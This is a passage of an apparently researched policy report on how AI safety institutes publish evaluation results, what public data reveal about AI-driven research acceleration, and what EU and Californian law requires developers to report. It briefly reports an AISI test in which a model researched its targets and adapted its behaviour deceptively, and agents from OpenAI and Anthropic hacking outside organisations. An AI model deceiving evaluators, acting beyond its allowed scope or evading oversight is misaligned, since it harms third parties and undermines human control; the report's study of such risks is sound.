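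A score is much less useful to an attacker. An attacker might learn from it which model has the weakest safeguards, which is a reason to delay publication until the developer has strengthened them, as security researchers do with software flaws. Withholding a score for hacking ability achieves less, since attackers cannot use an unreleased model and can test a released one themselves. AISI has disclosed that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested and has reported on the hacking abilities of named models, so it evidently considers such summaries safe to publish.

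The US government has been more cautious. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, links the June pause in CAISI's public reports to fears that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Officials called for the pause while they implemented a new executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

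Secrecy makes sense for a test built on unpatched software flaws or on intelligence about foreign hackers. The case for a secret threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold might train a model to score just below it, but the order allows the government to share its assessments with developers, so withholding the threshold from the public would not reliably prevent this.

The danger of misuse gives evaluators little reason to withhold results on AI research automation. A score for repairing failed training runs would not help anyone make a weapon or break into a network. Evaluators should still protect the tasks themselves from contamination.

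### Keeping developers willing to cooperate

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model for testing. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing and proposes a voluntary framework, under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and an evaluator that broke them might not be given the next model. AISI takes similar precautions by limiting each group of staff to what they need to know and using one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test.

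An evaluator should keep its promises to developers, but it can decide how much confidentiality to promise. AISI's reports on named models show that developers will accept some publication. The US government also has power over developers, even though its testing is voluntary. According to Forlini (2026), the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Semafor reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. A company under that kind of pressure is unlikely to withdraw from testing because an evaluator publishes a score. The UK probably has less leverage, because most of the leading developers are American.

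### Unreleased models and share prices

When a result on an unreleased model is published, rivals learn that the model exists and roughly how good it is. Developers keep their own measurements private for the same reason. This concern is much weaker once a model is released and anyone can test it, so it justifies delaying publication. But some models are never released, and their results could be delayed indefinitely. This is a particular problem for tracking research automation, because a developer can use such a model in its own research for as long as it likes.

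Test results can also move markets. When the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) sued for the framework's text in September, it noted in its complaint that two leading developers were reportedly preparing share offerings expected to be among the largest in history. Anthropic has since listed its shares. If a poor result might keep a major product off the market, traders would pay well to hear of it early. The usual remedy is to tell everyone at once, as governments do with employment figures. Keeping results secret for a long time makes the problem worse, because officials and company staff then have valuable information that other investors lack.

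### One result at four levels of detail

Suppose an institute has 50 private AI research tasks and asks a developer for stronger safeguards if its model scores above a threshold of 60%. It tests an unreleased model, which solves 31, or 62%. The institute could publish any of the following.

| Level of detail | What the public would read | Main reason to hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | "This training run's loss jumps at step 12,000. Find the fault." (With the logs and the answer) | Contamination, until the institute retires the task |
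| Score | The model solved 31 of 50 tasks | Commercial sensitivity, until release |
| Trend | The best score rose from 24% to 42% to 62% over a year | Commercial sensitivity of the latest point, until release |
| Threshold | The model scored above 60% | Commercial sensitivity, until release or until the public needs a warning |

Reporting only that the model passed a threshold can mislead readers, although it looks like a natural compromise because it reveals the least. With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 75%, so the model's true success rate could easily be below 60%. "Above 60%" leaves out that uncertainty, and it would also describe a model that solved every task. If the threshold is secret too, readers learn almost nothing about the model's ability.

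A trend is more useful to outsiders and can be published without naming anyone, as AISI did in most of its 2025 charts. But readers may still be able to identify the company when only a few make leading models and a jump in the trend coincides with a well-known release. If the tasks were about recovering viruses instead of repairing training runs, their text should stay private permanently, but the institute could treat the score and the trend much as it would for the training-run tasks.

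### What freedom-of-information law protects

In both countries anyone can request government records, and officials must release them unless an exemption applies. The exemptions roughly match the reasons for secrecy discussed above.

| What the exemption protects | UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | US Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Section 24; section 23 for security bodies | Exemption 1, for classified information |
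| Information from companies | Section 41 (given in confidence); section 43 (commercial interests) | Exemption 4 |
| Policy discussions inside government | Section 35 | Exemption 5 |
| Material that another law keeps secret | Section 44 | Exemption 3 |
| Unfinished research intended for publication | Section 22A | No separate exemption |

Section 23 may be the broadest obstacle in Britain. According to the National Archives, it covers information that security bodies supplied, directly or indirectly, and information that relates to them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) interprets "relates to" broadly. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and one of the listed bodies. Much of AISI's work on hacking could therefore be exempt from disclosure.

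The exemptions for company information, section 41 and Exemption 4, apply only to information that the government obtained from somebody else, such as a developer's confidential documents. A score that government staff worked out themselves fits that description less well, unless publishing it would reveal what the developer supplied. To withhold such a score, officials would probably need to rely on exemptions for security or policy or, in Britain, on section 43.

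No published British decision appears to concern AISI's own test results. The closest is the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), about a request for the evaluation of AI tools that the Home Office piloted on asylum applications. The Commissioner ruled in June that the department could withhold the information under sections 35 and 41. An earlier decision, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), involved AISI's parent department, which had cited national security to withhold information about the 2024 general election. The Commissioner rejected the complaint, but the department released part of the material during the investigation, so even an unsuccessful complaint can lead to some disclosure.

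The main American legal challenge concerns the rules for reviewing models, not the results. Protect Democracy asked for the review framework in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a first release of 132 pages that disclosed very little. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

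The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 records were messages to AI companies identifying the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government cited Exemptions 1 and 3 for these too, and added Exemption 4 because it had taken the partners' names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The national security claim is questionable. The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, so the claim holds only if officials classified the framework later or the August report was mistaken. There was no sign of a ruling by 6 November. Judges do not always accept exemption claims in full. In October, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*, a judge granted only part of the tax authority's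 motion to end a case over its AI "data cards". The agency wanted to withhold much of their content under Exemption 7(E), which covers law-enforcement methods.

Even a successful FOIA request may produce records too late to be useful, because several new models could appear while it is pending. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the US backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, when a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average.

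### Can the public trust tests it cannot see?

Critics worry that an evaluator that relies on developers will go easy on them. ABC News reports fears that the American centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the industry. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which probably makes it more dependent on developers' help. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the American framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns that officials could instead use their hidden power over releases to reward some companies and punish others.

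There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding, and AISI has published some that were awkward for developers. Eastern Eye describes a test that AISI halted after about an hour, in which a model researched its targets and adapted its behaviour to improve its chances of success. AISI said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting. Publishing this is evidence against AISI routinely withholding bad news, but it doesn't show whether AISI has withheld anything worse.

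Secrecy also prevents the public from assessing the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, according to Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that researchers and US allies outside the process have to guess how the government will apply the framework. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to publish it.

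Republican senator Ted Budd had made a more practical case in June, when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. Those reports are an easy case for publication, because DeepSeek releases its models openly and CAISI needed no confidential access to test them.

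AISI responds to such criticism by arguing that outside testing is valuable because the evaluator has no commercial interest in the result and can choose which risks to examine. It says this lets it check companies' claims, help them improve their safeguards and prepare the government for new risks. It adds that a state body can also draw on national security expertise. It doesn't offer to certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature.

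Most of these benefits are possible without publishing the results. A developer can fix a flaw that AISI reports privately, and ministers can prepare for a risk described in a confidential briefing. But AISI also says that independent checks support public confidence, and the public has little reason to be confident if it can't see the results.

AISI could partly remedy this by publishing a list of its test plans without the hazardous details. This would take little extra work, because AISI already writes down its methods and the form its main claims will take before it receives a model. Outsiders could then see which tests never led to a published result and ask why.

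## What can outsiders learn without the private data?

Anyone can test a released model, read the code of open projects and follow what researchers say in public, so outsiders can track AI capabilities fairly well. It is harder to tell how fast a company is currently moving, and harder still to tell why. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published a record of its models' prediction errors. METR found a sharp acceleration in it that had begun about nine months earlier, but the main public measures had shown no matching change.

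### Long tasks and capability scores

The best-known public trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on the same tasks, most of which involve software. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes. That is how long a skilled person would take, and the model may finish much faster. According to Naam's comparison, benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours by September, even at 80% reliability.

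The human completion times are the weak point in METR's time horizon estimates. METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and no one completed others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

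The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, so the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, because their times would be shorter than a typical expert's. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data, so even this public measure depends partly on unpublished records.

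Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks, so it covers a wider range of tasks. The frontier score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI looked for this acceleration in four metrics and found none in the one built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of work companies train for.

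A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running collection of posts, breaks the index down by company and points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration might likewise come from large-scale training on reasoning, which it adopted a year later than OpenAI.

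Nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious challenge to reading METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic as a sign of automation. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and it had seen far more than the index. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders who find nostalgebraist's explanation plausible cannot rule it out.

### How old is a public trend?

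Staff at AI companies often use a model before the public can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. The exact delay is rarely public, but a few dates put a lower limit on it or show how late outsiders found out about a model.

| What existed inside the company | Earliest documented date | What the public got, and when | Delay |
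|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were using | March 2026 | Models of the same class on general sale in June | At least two months |
| Training experiments on Astra-class models | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI's report on 6 September | 48 days |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | OpenAI's loss record on 22 November | About nine months |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 2026 | No release planned at the time | Open-ended |

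The public had to wait for the Mythos model itself, but the delay in the loss record held back only a measurement of models that were mostly on sale already. OpenAI notes that most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August was used to test safety and security improvements, so the July date doesn't show that researchers were relying on Astra for everyday work.

A fixed release delay hides more as progress speeds up. If a capability score rises by *g* points a year and staff get each model *L* years before the public, the company's best model is ahead of its best public one by about *g* × *L* points. Anthropic's own index used to rise by 13.6 points a year, when a two-month delay would have hidden 2.3 points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, and at that rate the same delay hides 4.8 points.

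Outsiders need longer to detect a change of pace than to learn about an individual model. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles in January. The company finishes a model every two months and releases each one two months later, and an observer needs to see three models after the change to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. The company finishes the third model after six months, and the observer sees it after eight. In those eight months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old rate.

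The gap between unreleased and public models is sometimes small. Two of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's chart share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. They differ from the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Holding back a variant of a released model therefore hides little. The larger risk is that a company holds back a whole generation. Toner and colleagues expect companies to keep their best models private for longer as automated research matters more to their competitive advantage. They also expect faster research to widen the gap, so public trends would be most out of date when people most needed them.

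### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's record of loss (log-perplexity), a measure of how badly its base models predict the company's own code, covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest model, which OpenAI has not released.

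Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year lowers perplexity by about 2% a year, and a fall of 0.156 lowers it by about 14%. The fitted line fell by about 0.117 in the nine months between the break and publication, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

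OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. For example, a passage with a total prediction error of 150 has a loss of 0.50 per token when split into 300 tokens, but 0.56 when a newer scheme splits it into 270 longer ones, even though the model predicts the text equally well. An effect of that size would be more than half of the decline from 2022 to 2025. It could have made early progress look slower than it was and so exaggerated the ratio, but it would not explain the steep fall after February unless OpenAI changed the scheme again.

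### Why nobody outside saw it

Calculating the loss requires the test text and the probabilities that the base model assigned to it. Outsiders had neither, because the test text is OpenAI's private code and customers get a finished model whose later training has changed its probabilities.

Outsiders could test the finished models, but those tests did not show the change. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index has a break at the time of the change. METR's researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than their usual reports. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason through a problem, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes.

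The earlier history of OpenAI's models fits this. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If reinforcement learning drove the gains in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining took over in 2026, the overall score could keep rising in a straight line, and someone watching only the score would miss the change in what was driving it.

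The loss record has the opposite weakness because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Mowshowitz notes that by this measure OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that the record OpenAI published "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which Kaplan, its chief science officer, presented as a response in kind. Anthropic had presumably been keeping such a record already, since twelve days is too short to build one from nothing.

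### Does the bend show automation?

OpenAI's researchers began to use agents heavily in 2026, and the timing suggests that agents may have contributed to the fall in loss, but larger training runs, better data or older ideas could have had the same effect. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. OpenAI's chart plots the loss only against dates.

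Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, show how unusual the bend is. In a common form,

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*,

where *E* is a floor that no model can get below, *A* and *α* are constants, and *C* is effective compute: the computing power used in training, multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. If *C* grows at a rate *r*, the loss falls at the rate

*α* × *r* × (*L* − *E*).

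As the loss approaches its floor, *L* − *E* shrinks, so the curve should flatten if effective compute grows steadily. For the curve to become seven times steeper, *r* must rise about sevenfold. If effective compute had been growing by 50% a year, for example, it would have to start growing about 18-fold a year. It would be hard for faster research alone to produce that change within a few months, and easier for a pretraining programme that had stalled and then restarted.

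gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is what happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

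A delay of this kind can produce a sharp bend in the curve even if the speed of research hasn't changed. Suppose a team makes steady progress for two and a half years but puts none of it into a model for the first two years, then releases all of it over the last six months. The curve is flat for two years and then falls at five times the team's true rate, because it shows 30 months of progress in six.

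GPT-4.5 is also evidence against attributing the 2026 fall in loss simply to automation. It came out in early 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.5, yet the two models had similar losses. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, so OpenAI could already reach that level by spending more on a model. Part of the 2026 fall therefore brought loss back to a level the company had reached before its agents were very useful.

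Anthropic's curve weakly supports the same reading. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI alone would produce that difference. However, the two companies tested their models on different text, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

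The next few models should help to decide between the explanations. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. If agents are speeding up the research, the curve should keep falling or steepen. OpenAI's unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the curve was still falling in November, but one more data point can't settle the question. At present, gw's explanation seems at least as good as automation, and both may be partly true.

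### Chips, staff and open code

Estimates of computing power and headcount could help separate the causes of improvement. If outsiders knew that a company's training compute had doubled, they could work out how much improvement to expect from that alone and ask what explained the rest. But the total number of chips is of little use without the split between research, training and serving customers, which companies seldom publish. A company can also move chips from one model to another within a week, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

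Hiring is easier for outsiders to observe. A company that stopped recruiting junior engineers but kept recruiting scientists might expect to automate engineering soon. Toner and colleagues warn that this sign could come late, because agents might take over much of employees' work well before companies change their hiring plans.

Surveys show what researchers believe. For a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Remarks by insiders can be more specific. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One person's habits are weak evidence about a company, but a chart of token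 use would not have revealed them.

Open-source projects give outsiders a complete record of who changed what and who reviewed it, which they lack for the large developers. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. Reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line on code from automated accounts that submit in bulk.

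This is useful but limited evidence that human review is not keeping up. If a project goes from 1,000 lines and 20 comments to 5,000 lines and 40 comments, the rate falls from 2 comments per 100 lines to 0.8, even though reviewers wrote twice as many comments. Agents may also write routine code that needs little discussion. A company with its own reviewers and monitors may supervise agents better than volunteers do, or worse if it is in a hurry.

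Public contests can show whether humans or AI agents found each improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In April 2026, METR sorted the contributions into human and agent work to see what such contests could show about research acceleration. The main drawback is scale, because some methods help little in small models and a great deal in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an invented example, one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A contest at the small scale would record almost none of that benefit.

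Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure progress in their own methods every few months, and asks them to publish the results. Publishing these results would help more than another public contest, because the companies can test each method at the scale where they use it.

### Could better data settle the argument?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues published the findings in January 2026, with a list of 14 indicators. Three seemed to them both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research is progressing, and what researchers inside the companies think is happening.

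Only the first of these has a regular public measure, METR's time horizon. For the second, the report suggests tracking how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed training loss. If it needs half as much as a year ago, its methods have become twice as efficient. This would address part of Raschka's complaint about OpenAI's chart by separating better methods from bigger training runs, but it would not show whether people or agents found those methods.

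The workshop also ranked research skills in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy. In January, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Owen and Bye's later test, in which agents had to invent a training technique, begins to fill the gap at the third. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of progress at the top level until shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move between the lower levels, which would give some idea of when it might reach the highest.

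Even so, the participants expected to keep disagreeing because they had different views of how AI research works. The report describes four of these views, and the last column of the table applies each to the bend in OpenAI's loss curve.

| Picture of AI research | What it predicts | How a supporter might explain the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the work, and each gain speeds up the next | The gains have begun to compound |
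| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but further gains become too hard to find | A burst of progress that will fade |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the rest hold back the whole | Agents cleared the engineering backlog, and human decisions will soon be the limit |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | People found better uses for their tools and remain essential |

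Both sides can also explain away evidence against them. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could call this a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software and predict a sudden catch-up. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress can take it as a sign that research is about to speed up. Those who expect slow progress can reply that these were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and checkable results, and that AI will soon run into the hard ones.

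More data of the same kind would not help much, because evidence changes the odds between two views by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow progress equally likely, and then learns that agents write nearly all of a company's code. If this had a 90% chance under the fast view and an 80% chance under the slow view, the probability of fast progress rises only from 50% to 53%. Suppose instead that they learn that agents have started to choose research directions as skillfully as senior scientists. If this had a 50% chance under the fast view and a 10% chance under the slow view, the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 83%.

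By this reasoning, the companies' most widely quoted figures, on code and agent hours, are among the least useful for settling the dispute. Some of the workshop's other indicators would better distinguish the competing views. One is the share of computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI, since managers are unlikely to use scarce chips to test an agent's ideas unless they trust its judgement. Another is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, as the expanding-pie view predicts. Outsiders would need the companies' records to measure either one.

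## What must developers already report to regulators?

Regulators can demand some of the records that outsiders lack. The EU and California already require developers to report, at least in outline, how they use their models internally, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. US federal law and British law impose no comparable duty. None of these laws requires a company to report a figure for how much of its research is done by AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues concluded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (August 2026) that American law leaves the vast majority of the useful information to voluntary disclosure.

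In a hypothetical case, a large developer finishes an internal review on 10 December 2026 and learns that agents now design 70% of its experiments, up from 30% in June. It last released a model in September, in both Europe and America. There has been no accident. Whether it must tell anyone about the change depends on the jurisdiction and, in Europe, on which model is designing the experiments.

### The EU's model reports

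The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this class by default. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

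The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign and follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, though doing so is not conclusive proof. When the Code appeared in July 2025, CSET called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

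A developer that has signed must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including whether it will use other AI systems to do so.

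The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, which may arise from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". If the developer tests research skills as part of that assessment, its report must include all the relevant results, an explanation of the scoring and at least five random samples from each evaluation, which is far more than any developer has to publish.

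However, the Code calls only for a description of the use of AI in research. A developer could write that its agents "contribute to most stages of experiment design" whether they did 30% or 70% of that work.

In the example, the agents might run on the September model. The Code's definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, so moving the agents into experiment design changes how the model is used. The developer must update its report if the change materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report, and then five business days to give it to the AI Office.

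If the developer decides that its argument still holds, the next routine update is due in March 2027, six months after the last. It can skip that update if a more capable model will go on sale within a month, or if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. If staff have only come to trust the same agents with more of the work, the developer could argue that no update was due, even though the way it does research has changed a great deal.

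The agents might instead run on a newer, unreleased model, which needs no Model Report until its release. The AI Office may have had some warning, because the September report should have outlined any plans to use other AI systems in development.

The AI Office could learn more from the developer's safety framework, which the developer must send it without redactions. Signatories divide the main systemic risks into measurable tiers and must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. A company with a tier for research automation would therefore have to forecast its own progress and explain the forecast.

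### Does the Act cover models used only inside a company?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. During the summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents, with some arguing that the research exemption covers them.

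The EU AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. Her quoted remarks do not mention research automation.

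Both sides can find support in the Act. Recital 97, part of its preamble, says that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could also argue that a model running only on its own servers in the United States has never been on the EU market. The AI Office could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

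The developers' argument seems fairly strong for a model that never goes on sale, because the Act mainly regulates products on the European market. It is much weaker for the September model in the example, because the exemption protects work on a model before release and that model is already out, whatever research it now helps with. Under this reading, a developer could keep its most advanced research agents hidden from the AI Office by not selling them.

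The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

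For research automation, the AI Office's power to request information may matter more than the reporting schedule. The office could ask the company in the example what share of its experiments are designed by agents, and the Act provides for fines if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The office would first have to know what to ask for, but Epoch AI's task list and OpenAI's published figures make that easier than it was a year ago.

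A developer also loses less by reporting to the AI Office than by publishing. Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Code requires a public summary of a Model Report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information. In the disclosure model, confidentiality lowers the proprietary cost but not the penalty a developer might expect from the regulator itself.

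### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model they deploy. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to somebody outside the company, so heavier internal use does not require a new report.

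A separate duty does cover internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company in the example might owe its next summary within weeks, but it need not mention the 70% there.

The reason is that the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition does not cover faster research, so the company would have to conclude that agents designing experiments made one of these outcomes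 more likely. The most plausible is loss of control. Even then, the state would receive only a summary, and one sentence saying that the company had reviewed its agents' growing role in research and found the risk low might be enough.

A developer also violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, which must explain how it assesses risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state could therefore seek a penalty from a developer that promised in its framework to strengthen safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of progress, then passed that point without strengthening them. A developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

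This arrangement favours vague promises. The Attorney General can more easily enforce a commitment that specifies a number than one that refers to "substantial" acceleration, as Google's did in 2025. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk has a similar weakness, because a developer can comply by saying little.

The public does not see the internal-use summaries, which California exempts from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need them. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries. A developer can also redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit,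 and keep the full text for five years.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who merely knew the 70% figure would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that researcher for reporting illegal conduct by the company, but a high level of automation is not illegal.

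### New York's version

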